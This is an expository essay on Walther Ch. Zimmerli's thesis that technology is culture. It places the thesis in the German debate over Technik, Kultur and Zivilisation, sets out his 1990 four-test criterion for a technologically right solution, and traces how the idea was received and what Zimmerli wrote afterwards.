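# Walther Ch. Zimmerli's "Technologie als 'Kultur'" and the thesis that technology is culture

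## Technology and culture in German thought before Zimmerli's book

The Swiss philosopher Walther Ch. Zimmerli, born in 1945, published *Technologie als "Kultur"* ("Technology as 'Culture'") with Olms in the 1990s. Its thesis is that modern technology is a form of culture and not a mere instrument. This goes against an old habit in German of separating machines from culture, and against the more widespread idea that a machine is only a means to an end, though an English reader may find the thesis close to obvious.

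According to *Prof. Dr. Walter Ch. Zimmerli*, a biography from Freiburg's institute for advanced studies (FRIAS), Zimmerli held chairs of philosophy at the Technical University of Braunschweig from 1978 to 1988, at Bamberg and Erlangen-Nuremberg until 1996, and at Marburg until 1999. He then became president of the private university of Witten/Herdecke. TUM-IAS, a Munich institute where he was later a fellow, dates his move to Volkswagen to 2002. FRIAS dates it to 1999, but a Bonn biography, the Center for Science and Thought's *Prof. Dr. Walther Ch. Zimmerli*, agrees with TUM-IAS. At Volkswagen he was founding president of AutoUni, the car maker's own university. He left in 2007 to run the Brandenburg Technical University in Cottbus until 2013. He therefore wrote the book before his years in industry, as a professor who had taught philosophy at a technical university for ten years.

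### Technik, Technologie and Kultur

German has two words, Technik and Technologie, for what English calls technology. Technik means tools, machines and procedures, and also skill in making and using them, so it covers both a brewery's equipment and a pianist's technique. Technologie was originally the name of a field of study, like Biologie, that would include a treatise on weaving but not the loom itself. According to Günter Ropohl's *Allgemeine Technologie* (2011), Johann Beckmann founded both the concept and the programme of Technologie in 1777 with his *Anleitung zur Technologie* ("Guide to Technology").

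Today, partly under the influence of English, Germans also use Technologie for modern, science-based technology itself. The usage has never fully settled. In their survey *Technik und Kultur*, Banse and Hauser (2010) write of "Techniktransfer" and soon afterwards of "Technologietransfer", and in a table they define Technologien as the production of knowledge about artefacts. The English word "technology" can refer to a loom, a treatise on looms or a chip factory, so an English translation of Zimmerli's title hides his choice of Technologie over Technik. He seems to have attached some importance to the difference, judging by the title of his 1990 essay *Handelt es sich bei der gegenwärtigen Technik noch um Technik?* ("Is present-day Technik still Technik?").

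Kultur is harder to define. In a wide sense it is everything people make and pass on, including ploughs and sewers. In a narrower sense it is the sphere of meaning, values and the arts, and people tend to use this sense when they sort things in everyday life. *Kultur oder Technik?*, an essay in a research magazine of the University of Stuttgart, uses Goethe's *Faust* as an example of Kultur and a telegraph pole as an example of Technik. It divides a Gothic cathedral between the two, counting the coloured window as cultural and the foundations as technical. The essay also includes a case that doesn't fit this division, the Völklingen ironworks, an imposing nineteenth-century steel plant on UNESCO's list of world cultural heritage. The counterexample is good but limited, because the works had already closed when it was listed. Someone attached to the narrow sense could answer that the plant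 became Kultur because it stopped making iron.

The older vocabulary did not require a division between technology and culture. Wiegerling (2018), in *Technik als Kultur*, points out that the Greek word techne covered both art and Technik, and that Leonardo and Michelangelo were both artists and engineers.

### Technology as a neutral means

On the instrumental view, technology is a neutral means, and only the ends it serves can be good or bad. A kitchen knife can be used to chop onions or to wound a neighbour, and in both cases the user, not the knife, deserves the praise or blame.

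This view has a lot in its favor because it keeps responsibility with people and discourages the kind of protest that smashes equipment and leaves its owners alone. Ropohl recalls that Marx mocked the machine breakers for fighting the machinery itself and not its capitalist use. Ropohl accepts this criticism, but he thinks that when the application goes wrong, for capitalist reasons or others, the failure still leads back to a problem with Technik itself.

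The example of the knife also favours the instrumental view, because people wanted to chop food before they had knives. *Technik als Lebensform*, which treats technologies as media, argues that means can also give rise to ends. Writing, money, printing, the railway and the internet did more than serve existing purposes. They created new uses, and people came to plan their lives around what had become possible. Nobody aimed to commute forty kilometres to an office before there were trains, for example. The same text allows that some techniques open up new ends far more than others. That seems right, and it means that the instrumental view can be a fair account of knives and a poor one of railways. Its defenders can still reply that people choose the new ends too, but the technology has helped determine which ends are available, so it is no longer clear in what sense it is neutral.

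### Kultur against Zivilisation

German critics of the machine generally saw it as part of Zivilisation, which they ranked below Kultur, rather than as neutral. In *Jenseits von Kultur und Zivilisation*, the historian Eike-Christian Heine (2016) describes how writers on technology in the first third of the twentieth century argued almost entirely in these two terms. Kultur, in a narrow and honorific sense, stood for education, inwardness, feeling and freedom. Zivilisation stood for the material and superficial, the rule of the masses, and a mechanical organisation that threatened to enslave people. The English word "civilisation" lacks this contempt, so the texts are easy to misread in translation. Writers disagreed over which of the two Technik belonged to, and assigning it to Zivilisation was a way of disparaging it.

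Heine's example of the hostile position is Houston Stewart Chamberlain, whose racist and antisemitic *Grundlagen* of 1898 was eagerly read by conservatives. Chamberlain warned that the human drive for knowledge would fall into "eternal sterility" if it served mere Zivilisation, and that only Kultur offered protection. Emperor Wilhelm II admired Chamberlain but was enthusiastic about new machines.

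From about 1890 to 1930, German engineers campaigned for recognition of Technik as a "Kulturfaktor", a factor of culture. They had a practical reason to do so. Prussia gave its technical universities the right to award doctorates in 1899, which made engineers formally equal to philologists and lawyers but did not bring them the same prestige. Adolf Ernst, a Stuttgart professor, had already published an essay on Kultur and Technik in 1888. Max Eyth, an engineer and popular author, ranked the genius of inventors equal to that of poets and concluded that all cultural life rests on inventions. Alois Riedler, rector of the technical university in Berlin, said in a speech for the Emperor's birthday in January 1900 that intellectual and material culture are inseparable and that engineering is a cultural profession in both respects.

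Riedler's claim is stronger than Eyth's. Opponents could accept Eyth's claim that cultural life rests on inventions and still deny that inventions are themselves culture. Riedler's claim that the two are inseparable leaves less room for that reply, because if there is no intellectual culture apart from material culture, machines can't be merely its foundation.

The First World War changed the argument less than one might expect. Oswald Spengler's *Der Untergang des Abendlandes* ("The Decline of the West"), which began to appear in 1918, gave the old contrast its most successful form. Spengler argued that in the great cities of a late civilisation, technical work stops serving life and begins to tyrannise it. Robert Musil, who had trained as an engineer before becoming a novelist, attacked the book angrily. Most of the educated elite criticised Spengler's method but, as Heine reports from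 Fritz Ringer's study of that class, agreed with the substance.

Carl Weihe replied from the engineers' side. He took over the journal of the association of graduate engineers in 1920 and renamed it *Technik und Kultur* in 1922. Weihe wanted engineers to work at a synthesis of "being" and "ability", or Kultur and Zivilisation, so that neither would suppress the other. In his view, if they did this, nobody need fear Spengler's prophecies. His conciliatory answer concedes a good deal, because it accepts the division between Kultur and Zivilisation and asks only that the two coexist.

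The campaign was also a bid for status. Heine cites Burkhard Dietz's verdict that the journal's early volumes show a great need for recognition and some envy of established academics. This self-interest helps to explain Heine's main finding, that almost nobody in these decades asked what engineers owed to the people their work affected. Walther Rathenau, who wrote about responsibility in organising industrial production, is the prominent exception. Writers usually asked how highly to rank Technik, and they could rank it high or low without looking at what any particular machine did.

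Banse and Hauser count the engineers' talk of Technik as a "Kulturfaktor" (cultural factor) among the simplifications that have hampered the subject. The term makes Technik something that promotes culture and makes life more worth living, but need not itself belong to culture. People could therefore fully accept the engineers' slogan without counting machines as culture. Another simplification limits culture to the fine arts, which excludes Technik by definition.

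### Snow's two cultures

After the Second World War, part of this quarrel came to be discussed under an English phrase, "the two cultures". C. P. Snow, a novelist who had started out as a physicist, used it in a 1959 Cambridge lecture to describe literary intellectuals and natural scientists, who he said were comparable in intelligence but had almost stopped communicating. In his best-known example, he asked well-read people at parties whether they could describe the second law of thermodynamics, which he considered the scientific equivalent of asking whether they had read a work of Shakespeare's. They responded coldly and said they could not.

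Snow used "culture" largely as an anthropologist would, for the shared habits and assumptions of a group, so his phrase "two cultures" fits the German contrast awkwardly. Chamberlain and Spengler denied that the technical world was Kultur, while Snow said that scientists had a culture of their own and that literary intellectuals were ignorant of it. His two cultures are groups of people, and he blamed schools and universities for the gap between them. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether technical objects themselves are culture.

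German authors nevertheless took up the phrase, and Banse and Hauser treat its popularity as a symptom of the older estrangement between Technik and Kultur. Zimmerli was among those who resisted it. On 31 December 1988, the *Braunschweiger Zeitung*, a local newspaper, published his *Aufgaben der Geisteswissenschaften in einer technologischen Welt* ("Tasks of the humanities in a technological world"), subtitled as theses against the theory of two cultures.

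### Ropohl's general technology

Günter Ropohl (1939–2017), who had studied both mechanical engineering and philosophy, set out to close Snow's gap with a theory. *Allgemeine Technologie* ("General Technology") first appeared in 1979 as *Eine Systemtheorie der Technik*. Ropohl later swapped the title and subtitle because he did not want readers to connect his systems theory with that of the prominent sociologist Niklas Luhmann. The new title returns to Beckmann's sense of the word. The book's cover text defines general technology as the study of the basic principles of Technik, joining engineering and social science with philosophy. Ropohl intended it for engineers and teachers as much as for philosophers. The word "general" distinguishes it from the separate branches of engineering. In the first preface, Ropohl complains that specialists in those branches keep circling the same tree and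 never see the wood.

Such a science studies more than machinery. Ropohl starts from action and treats a person, an organisation and a whole society as acting systems of increasing size. An artefact is also a system, which he calls a "Sachsystem". When people use an artefact, part of the action passes to it, and person and artefact together form a sociotechnical system. Ropohl's opening example is the computer, which he describes first as an object, then in its use, and then in its origins. All three belong to what he means by Technik. According to Banse and Hauser, he wanted to replace the picture of Technik as applied natural science with one that includes the social and economic conditions in which people make and use artefacts.

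Ropohl lists several consequences of using artefacts, including changes to nature, the shaping of human action, dependence on supply systems, irreversibility and alienation. A user who depends on a supply network and cannot easily go back is not just using a neutral tool, such as a kitchen knife.

Ropohl was just as firm in rejecting the opposite view, that technology follows a law of its own and turns people into its playthings, which he called mystification. Martin Heidegger had said that Technik in its essence is something human beings cannot master by themselves. Ropohl disagreed, holding that people should in principle be able to manage what they make. He conceded that they were currently managing badly, and cited pollution, wasted resources and degrading factory work. Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt's *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente* later set his ethics of technology beside Zimmerli's.

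Ropohl includes people and society in Technik, but he is less definite about whether it also includes culture. In the first preface, he calls the symbiosis of human beings and Technik a "sociocultural reality" that industrial society reached long ago. But in the book's introduction, he describes a cultural lag, in which people are only now beginning to develop the intellectual and moral powers they need to master their technology. That passage still treats culture as separate from Technik and behind it.

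Banse and Hauser see a related weakness in sociotechnical accounts generally, which in practice often reduce the social side to economics. They add a wider conception of Technik as a product of culture, and cite the sociologist Karl Hörning's 1985 observation that the usefulness of technology is always partly a matter of cultural interpretation. Expectations that no engineer designed affect whether people take up a device, use it badly or ignore it. *Zur Einleitung*, another Stuttgart text, likewise describes Technik as an expression of the culture around it. Yet a product or an expression of culture may still be separate from that culture, just as a factor of culture may. If Kultur means everything people make and pass on, technology belongs to it by definition. The dispute is about Kultur in the narrower sense, the sphere of meaning and values, and whether technology is part of that sphere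 or merely acts on it, for good or ill.

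## Zimmerli's argument that technology is culture

Zimmerli seems to have come to the question of culture through the question of responsibility. The subtitle of *Technik* (1976), a small volume he edited, is the question of whether we know what we are doing. A 1986 conference in Braunschweig led to his edited volume *Technologisches Zeitalter oder Postmoderne* (1988) ("Technological Age or Postmodernity"). The word Kultur entered his titles with *Technikverantwortung in der Unternehmenskultur* (1994), on responsibility for technology in company culture, where it means the habits and values of a firm.

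Two longer texts show his reasoning. One is a lecture to agricultural economists, Zimmerli (1990), *Der Stellenwert des technischen Fortschritts aus philosophischer Sicht* ("The place of technical progress from a philosophical point of view"). The other is a chapter on technical knowledge, Zimmerli (2018), *Die Hermeneutik des technischen Wissens und die Zukunft der Bildung*. The 2018 date is that of the online copy, but the references stop at 2009, so he probably wrote the chapter around then. In it he cites the second edition (2005) of *Technologie als "Kultur"* only for the formula "Wissen ist Machen" (knowing is making), so this is the one claim he himself traces to the book. The rest of both texts is evidence of how he thought before and after the book, which may put things differently.

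Two publications from 1988 already point towards the thesis. One is Zimmerli's essay *Technik als Natur des westlichen Geistes* ("Technik as the nature of the Western mind"), which appeared in a philosophy magazine (Zimmerli 1988). The title equates two terms that Aristotle opposed. As Wiegerling recounts, Aristotle defined nature as whatever carries its cause within itself and Technik as its opposite. "Geist", mind or spirit, is also the first part of "Geisteswissenschaften", German for the humanities. Zimmerli seems to have been placing technology at the centre of Western thought, though the title alone is weak evidence of his argument.

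The other is his set of newspaper theses against the two cultures. Zimmerli returns to the subject in the later chapter, where he refers to a volume he edited in 1990, *Wider die "Zwei Kulturen"* ("Against the 'Two Cultures'"). He objects that dividing knowledge into natural sciences and humanities leaves out engineering and the social sciences. Anyone who speaks of two or three cultures, he writes, can't count to four. The joke is good, but the argument is limited, because a fourth culture gives engineers the standing that Snow gave to physicists without making a turbine part of culture.

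### The 1990 lecture on progress

Zimmerli wanted to explain to the agricultural economists why people had lost trust in progress. He borrowed the order of a medical consultation, with a case history, a diagnosis and a proposed therapy.

Zimmerli begins with the word "progress". A disease and a promising child can both make rapid progress, so progress need not be good. Following the Munich philosopher Robert Spaemann, he says that talk of progress presupposes a field in which it happens and a goal that makes some changes count as improvements. Reaching the goal is not itself progress, and nobody describes completing a house as progress in building it. Some progress has no stated goal. The evolution of Homo sapiens was an advance on other living things, but calling it an advance doesn't specify where evolution was heading. Zimmerli also distinguishes particular advances from "progress" in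 the singular, an idea about the whole movement of history, so a party can oppose progress in the singular and still make progress with voters.

Zimmerli's first thesis is that the prevailing attitude to progress is ambivalent in two ways. Some people want more progress and others oppose it. The opponents also tend to see their opposition as truly progressive, while many supporters of progress see that opposition as backward.

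The second thesis concerns the history of the idea of progress. On Zimmerli's account, the Greeks mostly used the word for the course of a single life. Christianity introduced the idea of history as a line from the creation to the return of Christ. Medieval thinkers held that the arts and sciences accumulate, and Duns Scotus used this to argue, against tradition, that the moderns had truth on their side. Francis Bacon then made social and political progress depend on progress in the sciences and the mechanical arts. Since knowledge can always grow, progress changed from movement towards a goal into an open-ended process.

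Eighteenth-century thinkers extended the idea of progress to economics, politics and morality. Condorcet imagined a science that could produce and steer progress as well as foresee it, and for Kant progress meant progress towards the better. Marx demanded economic as well as political freedom. Darwin reversed the order by holding that people define the product of evolution as better, although evolution does not aim at something better. For Nietzsche progress was a fiction. Both enthusiasm and pessimism about progress continued into the twentieth century, so Zimmerli finds technocracy alongside technophobia.

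The whole lecture is nine pages long, so this history can only be a sketch. It bears on the later thesis, though Zimmerli doesn't say so. If people came to value technical progress through theology and politics, then its prestige has a cultural history.

Zimmerli's third thesis names three developments that undermined the idea over the preceding two decades:

- The oil crises made people aware that resources are finite, and the Club of Rome's report on the limits to growth cast doubt on the link between progress and quantity.
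- Philosophers of science after Thomas Kuhn stopped treating the succession of theories as a simple gain in rationality. If science has no clear internal criterion of progress, Zimmerli reasons, factors outside science probably help to determine its direction.
- Environmental damage showed that an advance in one area can cost too much when it endangers the ecological balance of the whole.

The point about Kuhn is the least secure. Engineers can agree that one pump uses less fuel than another even if philosophers disagree over how to compare theories. But Zimmerli needs only the weaker claim that scientific success doesn't guarantee that a development is good, and the other two developments support this claim without Kuhn.

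Zimmerli also disagrees with critics of technology such as the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had described modern technology as restless, driving people on under a "swim or sink" imperative. He accepts much of this diagnosis but thinks that such phrases confuse technical with social progress and so lead to the wrong remedy. He also blames engineers, many of whom he calls stone-deaf to criticism and nostalgic for the 1950s.

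In his own therapy, Zimmerli keeps the idea of progress but argues that people have to supply the ethical reflection. Earlier thinkers expected technical progress to bring moral progress, but it doesn't do so by itself. For Zimmerli, morality consists of the rules that hold between people, which bring respect to those who follow them and ostracism to those who break them. Ethics is the theory that justifies such rules. An engineer who follows the customs of the profession may be moral in this sense without having asked any ethical question about them.

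Zimmerli defines the future as what we want or fear, not as what will happen without human action. An assessment of consequences must therefore judge the available technical options by the values that show in our wants and fears, rather than extrapolate trends. He adds, with a pun on Gewissen (conscience) and Wissen (knowledge), that the future requires hard thinking and good knowledge more than a good conscience.

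This usefully corrects anyone who treats a forecast outcome as inevitable. But it goes too far, because people who fear their well will run dry need some forecast of the water level before they can choose between pumps.

### The technologically right solution

In the fourth thesis, Zimmerli turns ethical reflection into a procedure. He says that a technical solution, which does the job someone set, is not enough. One must also ask whether it is the "technologically right" solution, meaning that its consequences also pass value-based tests. He admits that one could name almost any number of tests and picks out four, each a kind of compatibility.

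The resource test is whether a solution uses resources sparingly or renews them. The social test applies the same criterion to relations between people, including politics, and the environmental test applies it to the natural surroundings that the solution's consequences may affect. The last test is compatibility with the future, which Zimmerli concedes may sound strange. He means the room for action that remains to us and to later generations, and he calls it the "ultima ratio", or last resort, of ethics.

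Zimmerli gives no farming example, so this one is only illustrative. A farmer in a dry district drills a deep well and irrigates maize. The yield doubles, and the pump is a technical success.

The resource test compares the water pumped each year with the rain that refills the aquifer. Even if the two balance, the well can still fail the social test if it dries out the shallower wells of neighbours who can't afford to drill deeper. The environmental test covers the stream that the same groundwater feeds and the fertiliser that irrigation washes into it. The test of the future concerns what the farmer's successors will still be able to do. A thirty-year loan that only irrigated maize can repay would tie them to one crop, even if the water lasts.

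A smaller pump with drip irrigation, a shared limit on pumping and a mix of crops might pass all four tests. This combination might also produce less food at a higher price, which is itself a social harm. Zimmerli doesn't rank the tests or say how much harm is too much, and in his fourth thesis he leaves the details to be settled case by case. The tests therefore work better as a list of things to examine than as a way to decide.

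Zimmerli's definition of the future as what we want or fear causes a further difficulty. Those who will farm the land in sixty years don't yet want or fear anything, so by this definition they count only so far as people now alive care about them. His mention of later generations suggests that he wanted them to count for more than that.

### What he means by Technik and Technologie

In the lecture Zimmerli doesn't define Technik or Technologie, but he uses the two adjectives differently. "Technisch" covers whether a device does its job, and "technologisch" takes in its consequences and the values by which people judge them. This differs from both Beckmann's sense of Technologie, the study of Technik, and the current sense, science-based technology. It may keep something of Beckmann's sense, because the technologically right solution requires someone to reflect on the technical one. Ropohl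 used Technologie for a theory of the principles of Technik, whereas a "technologically right" solution is one that people have judged acceptable by their values.

Zimmerli does not keep to this contrast. In the later chapter he derives Technik from the Greek techne and notes that this makes it seem closer to skill and art than to knowledge. He presents this opposition as traditional and thinks it is breaking down. He then uses technical knowledge and technological knowledge, apparently interchangeably. "Technologisierung" is his word for the process by which people have begun to make parts of nature themselves and to model the world on computers. If there is a pattern, Technologie here means Technik that has merged with science. This is close to ordinary modern usage but differs from the distinction in the lecture, which concerns values and consequences.

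It would therefore be unsafe to read the 1990 contrast into the book's title. In the title of his 1990 essay on "long waves" of technical development, Zimmerli asks whether present-day Technik is still Technik. The question fits the idea that science had changed Technik so much that it needed another word, but it doesn't give a definition.

The quotation marks around "Kultur" are equally hard to interpret. Zimmerli leaves them out when he lists the second edition in his bibliography. The marks may signal that he was taking a term of praise from the older German debate and using it against the people who had used it, but this is a guess.

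### From making to culture

Zimmerli explains that the formula "knowing is making" combines two older ideas. Bacon held that science is power and that one can conquer nature only by obeying it. Giambattista Vico wrote in 1710 that the true and the made are convertible, so people can fully know only what they have made. Zimmerli points out that Vico's idea, taken literally, supports the division into two cultures, because people can fully know language and history, which they made, but not nature.

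Zimmerli reads Bacon and Vico together. People now make parts of nature by technical means, so by Vico's standard they can know those parts. He finds this clearest in information technology, which has led people since the middle of the twentieth century to understand the world as something they can imitate. He also describes molecular biology laboratories where computers have taken over some of the work once done in Petri dishes, calculating genetic combinations and in a sense testing them.

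Zimmerli also discusses hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation that became the method of the humanities. A reader understands a whole text through its parts and the parts through the whole, correcting a first opinion with each round. Zimmerli finds the same circular process in technical work, where people start with a skill, use it, apply knowledge to it and return with a better skill. He says that we practise our way upwards, whereas followers of Karl Popper said that we err our way upwards. He also writes that technological civilisation has become part of our present-day culture.

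He doesn't set this out as a formal argument. A reconstruction from the chapter, with a first premise that he leaves unstated, might run:

1. Culture, in the narrower sense, is the sphere in which people understand themselves and their world through what they have made, such as language and history.
2. Modern technology is also a way of understanding through making, in which skill and knowledge correct each other.
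3. By means of it, people now make part of what used to count as nature.
4. Technology therefore belongs to culture in the narrower sense and is more than an instrument.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is doubtful as a general claim. Bakers leavened bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. Zimmerli himself compares ignorance to the Hydra, because every answer that people apply in technology raises new questions. Makers may know how to produce a thing but have little idea of its consequences, which was the worry behind the four tests.

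The third premise is easier to defend because Zimmerli claims only that we make nature in part. But he supports it with a principle he takes from Alan Turing's work on computing machines, that we can make whatever we can imitate technologically. This doesn't hold outside computation, since simulating a storm doesn't produce one. Zimmerli recognizes the problem and asks how well such models match reality, which leads him back to experiments.

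### Objections to the thesis

The thesis is trivial in the wide sense of Kultur, but it did have opponents. Fuchs (2020) reports in *Technik ist Kultur* that many scholars, especially in Germany, denied it because technology destroys the environment and human beings. They were using Kultur as a term of praise, so appealing to the wide sense doesn't answer their objection. Ropohl, who also counts technology as an integral part of culture, warns more generally in *Technikbegriffe zwischen Äquivokation und Reflexion* that discussing concepts can produce a useful rule for speaking but can't replace analysis of the problems.

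The chapter suggests an answer, though Zimmerli doesn't present it as one. He says technological civilisation has *become* part of present-day culture. In the wide sense of "culture" it always was, so he must mean something narrower, and the context suggests he means Bildung, the German ideal of education and self-formation. Humboldt's tradition tied Bildung to the humanities and left engineering out. On this reading, the thesis is a historical claim about what an educated person now needs to know and be able to do. That claim isn't trivial, because it could be false. It is also narrower than the book's title suggests, because it applies to one period and has little bearing on technology as such.

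A defender of the instrumental view can accept all this and still hold that a tool may have enormous cultural effects and remain a means. Tractors changed village life, but farmers bought them to plough. *Technik als Lebensform* argues that techniques also create new uses, but this doesn't refute the defender's reply, because means can influence ends and still be means.

Zimmerli's lecture offers only a weak reply to the instrumental view. He does not judge a technology by its ends alone, since the farmer's well can fail his tests even though growing food is a blameless purpose. But he still separates the technical solution from values, and a defender of the instrumental view could add side effects to the account and keep the rest. The formula from the book offers a better reply. If making is a form of knowing, technology is one of the ways people understand the world, not just something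 they apply after they have understood it. A chemist, for example, may confirm a compound's structure by synthesising it. This reply is convincing for laboratory work but much less so for technologies such as the tractor.

The thesis also does not determine which technology is good. Culture includes bad things, such as propaganda films, although the German word Kultur has such positive connotations that "technology is culture" can sound like a recommendation. Zimmerli's four tests do give grounds for preferring one solution to another, but he had formulated them by 1990 without relying on the thesis, and someone who regards technology as a mere instrument can use them just as well.

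Zimmerli does not spell out a connection in the lecture or the chapter, but one can be reconstructed. People expect to argue about their schools and laws and to change them, but they often treat technical progress as something that simply happens to them. If they regarded technology as culture, they would expect to argue about it and change it too, and the four tests would give them something definite to argue about.

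## How the thesis was received and what Zimmerli did with it later

The longest published response to Zimmerli seems to be in *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente*, by the Protestant theologian Gräb-Schmidt (2002). She spends nearly 150 pages on him, about forty more than on Ropohl, and discusses his ethics of technology more than his thesis about culture. Reviews of *Technologie als "Kultur"* are hard to find. The book reached a second edition, so it must have had readers, but few of them seem to have responded to it in print.

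### A theologian on Zimmerli's ethics

Gräb-Schmidt wrote the study as her habilitation, the qualification German universities traditionally expect of future professors, and the Protestant theology faculty at Tübingen recommended it for publication. Her main claim is that every ethics rests on a particular understanding of human beings and their reality. If she is right, an engineer who tries to do ethics without such an understanding is relying on one without realizing it.

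Gräb-Schmidt maintains this against discourse ethics and other procedural approaches. Discourse ethics, best known from the work of Jürgen Habermas, counts a norm as valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a fair discussion. Its rules for discussion assume that people can give reasons and should act on them, which is already a view of what people are, although the approach seems to need no doctrine of human nature. Gräb-Schmidt also objects that utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, oversimplify the basic theoretical questions. Anyone who adds up welfare needs some prior idea of what is good for a human being.

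The publisher's description of Gräb-Schmidt's book does not place Zimmerli in either camp, but her principle bears on his four tests for a technologically right solution. The last test, compatibility with the future, protects later generations' room for action. This makes most sense if human beings are above all creatures who choose, so the tests are less independent of beliefs about human nature than they look. A farmer who believes God entrusted the land to the family might think that the grandchildren need the land itself more than they need options.

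Gräb-Schmidt also ends with freedom, in an epilogue on the Christian understanding of it as the horizon of an ethics of technology. In the Lutheran tradition, freedom is first of all a gift from God, which new technology can neither increase nor diminish. She and Zimmerli could therefore both appeal to freedom and still disagree about what a technology puts at risk.

Her principle seems right, but it doesn't imply that people must settle their view of humanity before they can judge a technology. The farmer's neighbours can agree on a pumping limit for different reasons, some religious and some not. A short list of tests is useful partly because it allows such agreement.

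Gräb-Schmidt also holds that the ethics of technology concerns human action in general and not only technologists. Someone who accepted that technology is culture would probably hold a similar view, but she could hold it without accepting the thesis. She headed her chapter on Zimmerli *Teil D. Das Technikethikverständnis von Walter Christoph Zimmerli* ("Walter Christoph Zimmerli's understanding of the ethics of technology"). Christian Schwarke, another theologian, reviewed her study in 2004, so it drew at least one response. This discussion is good evidence that theologians took Zimmerli seriously as an ethicist, but weak evidence that anyone took up his thesis about culture.

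### Later German work on technology and culture

Several later authors chose titles close to Zimmerli's, but this is poor evidence of influence, because Germans had been pairing technology and culture in titles since the 1880s. The philosopher of technology Christoph Hubig published *Technologische Kultur* in 1997. His view is easiest to compare with Zimmerli's in his chapter in *Technik und Kultur* (2010), edited by Gerhard Banse and Armin Grunwald. That volume opens with the survey by Banse and Hauser.

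Hubig observes there that people define Kultur by contrast with civilisation, with the lifeworld (the everyday world that people share before any theory) or with systems such as the economy. He finds no common interest behind these contrasts and so no single concept of culture. He proposes to start from the contrast with nature and to draw it within things instead of between them. A garden hedge, for example, is natural because it grows by itself and artificial because someone planted and clipped it. Zimmerli puts modern technology inside culture, whereas Hubig would use "culture" for an aspect of a thing rather than a region it belongs to. There would then be no need to class a cathedral's windows as culture and its foundations as technology. It might also mean that the question of whether technology belongs to the sphere of meaning is badly put.

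The volume grew out of two meetings in Karlsruhe in 2008. Its subtitle refers to relations of conditioning and influence, so Banse and Grunwald start from technology and culture as two things that act on each other, while Zimmerli claims that technology belongs to culture. Grunwald's own chapter treats technicisation as both a condition of cultural development and a danger to it. Technical rules make life reliable, but people may also begin to picture themselves in technical terms. The philosopher Peter Janich observes that technology has no place in the usual idea of culture until it is old and goes to a museum, which fits the Völklingen ironworks. Zimmerli did not contribute to the volume, and none of its chapter or section headings mentions him.

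Wiegerling gave his lecture *Technik als Kultur* in Konstanz in June 2018, four weeks after Zimmerli had lectured there. His title is nearly Zimmerli's, but his claim is weaker. He says that culture and technology cannot exist without each other but are not identical, because culture also has a dimension of values. In his view, cultures produce values, and technology consolidates and spreads them. He allows that technology produces values too, but only in an indirect or derived way.

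Wiegerling's position depends heavily on that qualification, because he also says that technology develops a normativity of its own and makes new needs and purposes possible. Railway timetables, for instance, gave ordinary people a reason to care about single minutes. With enough ingenuity, one could describe any new value, including punctuality, as an older one that technology merely sharpened.

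He is more convincing on resistance. He argues that a stable culture can be recognized partly by what it refuses, including spheres it closes to public or commercial access even where technology would open them, as when a monastery bans telephones. If technology simply is culture, it is harder to say what is resisting what. Zimmerli could answer that one part of culture often restrains another, as law restrains the press, but then the slogan no longer explains the resistance and one has to look at the parts.

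Wiegerling takes much of his argument from Janich, who taught philosophy at Marburg from 1980 to 2007 and was therefore Zimmerli's colleague there in the late 1990s. Janich held that scientific knowledge depends on practical skill and on doing things in the right order. Even geometry, he argued, depends on the craft of making flat surfaces and straight edges. His best example is a calculator that gives wrong answers. It obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does, so people can't judge it faulty by physics alone, but only because they want correct sums from it.

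Janich's argument covers cases where the formula "knowing is making" is weak. A tractor that won't start still obeys the laws of nature, and people call it broken because it doesn't do what they want. A full description of a machine as a machine therefore has to mention human purposes. A defender of the instrumental view can also accept this, since the purposes still come from people.

### Zimmerli on civilisation and the digital

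Zimmerli went on writing about technology, mostly under headings other than Kultur. In 2011 he published "Kolonialisierung – revisited", an essay on aspects of a philosophy of technological civilisation. "Kolonialisierung" presumably alludes to Habermas, who argued that markets and bureaucracies colonise the lifeworld. The essay probably belongs to the proceedings of the 2008 German philosophy congress, which Gethmann (2011) edited as *Lebenswelt und Wissenschaft* ("Lifeworld and Science"). Zimmerli may not have meant "Zivilisation" in Spengler's disparaging sense, and we cannot tell from the title whether he defended the culture thesis again in 2011.

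Zimmerli wrote "Technologisierung und Pluralisierung – ein Januskopf" for a volume in honour of the philosopher Klaus Kornwachs. The Janus head suggests that he saw technologisation and growing diversity as two faces of one development, which would be a reply to critics who expect technology to make everything alike. He kept his term Technologisierung, but using it does not by itself restate the contrast he drew in 1990 between technical and technologically right solutions. The essay is in the volume's opening part, on whether we can grasp what we do, rather than in the part on the culture of technology.

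In the Konstanz lecture, *Analog oder digital?*, Zimmerli (2018) took up the analog and the digital, which people usually treat as opposites, and looked for each in the other. He described philosophy as a sewage works for concepts, a pun on the German for "clarify", and asked who can't count to three, much as he had once joked about people who speak of two or three cultures. In *Was ist Digitalität?*, which contains the version published in 2021, Hauck-Thum and Noller summarise his conclusion as the claim that the analog and the digital are interwoven. A digital thermometer may illustrate this, since its display jumps from one number to the next while the temperature it measures rises smoothly.

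The lecture's subtitle refers to philosophising after the end of philosophy. In the abstract for *Analog oder digital?*, a 2019 Munich version, Zimmerli says that people's understanding of themselves and the world is undergoing an epochal change that amounts to a farewell to core elements of Western thought. He calls it an anti-Platonic and anti-Cartesian experiment.

The Platonic part concerns unity and plurality. Plato looked for one form behind the many things that resemble it. Zimmerli's headings refer to the folk tale of the hare and the hedgehog. In the tale, the hedgehog wins a race by placing his wife, who looks just like him, at the far end of the field, so that the hare mistakes the two for one animal. The tale illustrates a world full of perfect copies well, if that is how Zimmerli used it.

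Descartes wanted knowledge so certain that even an evil demon could not deceive him about it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a human being in conversation, so a successful deception counts in the machine's favour. Zimmerli calls this the rehabilitation of deception.

Zimmerli's 1988 title called Technik the nature of the Western mind, but thirty years later he presents digital technology as a departure from the core of Western thinking. The two views may be compatible, since a tradition can produce the thing that undoes it, but he doesn't connect them in the later abstract. He also doesn't use the culture thesis there or distinguish Technik from Technologie. His remarks about how people understand themselves would fit the thesis, but they would also fit many others.

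Hauck-Thum and Noller do draw a broadly similar distinction. They use "digitalisation" for the technical conversion of analog into digital information, and "Digitalität" for what that conversion means for the world people live in. In an interview in their volume, Felix Stalder, a Swiss scholar of culture and media, says that digitality relates to digitalisation as book culture relates to literacy. He defines culture as shared meaning and the negotiations through which people arrive at it, which is a version of the narrower sense of Kultur.

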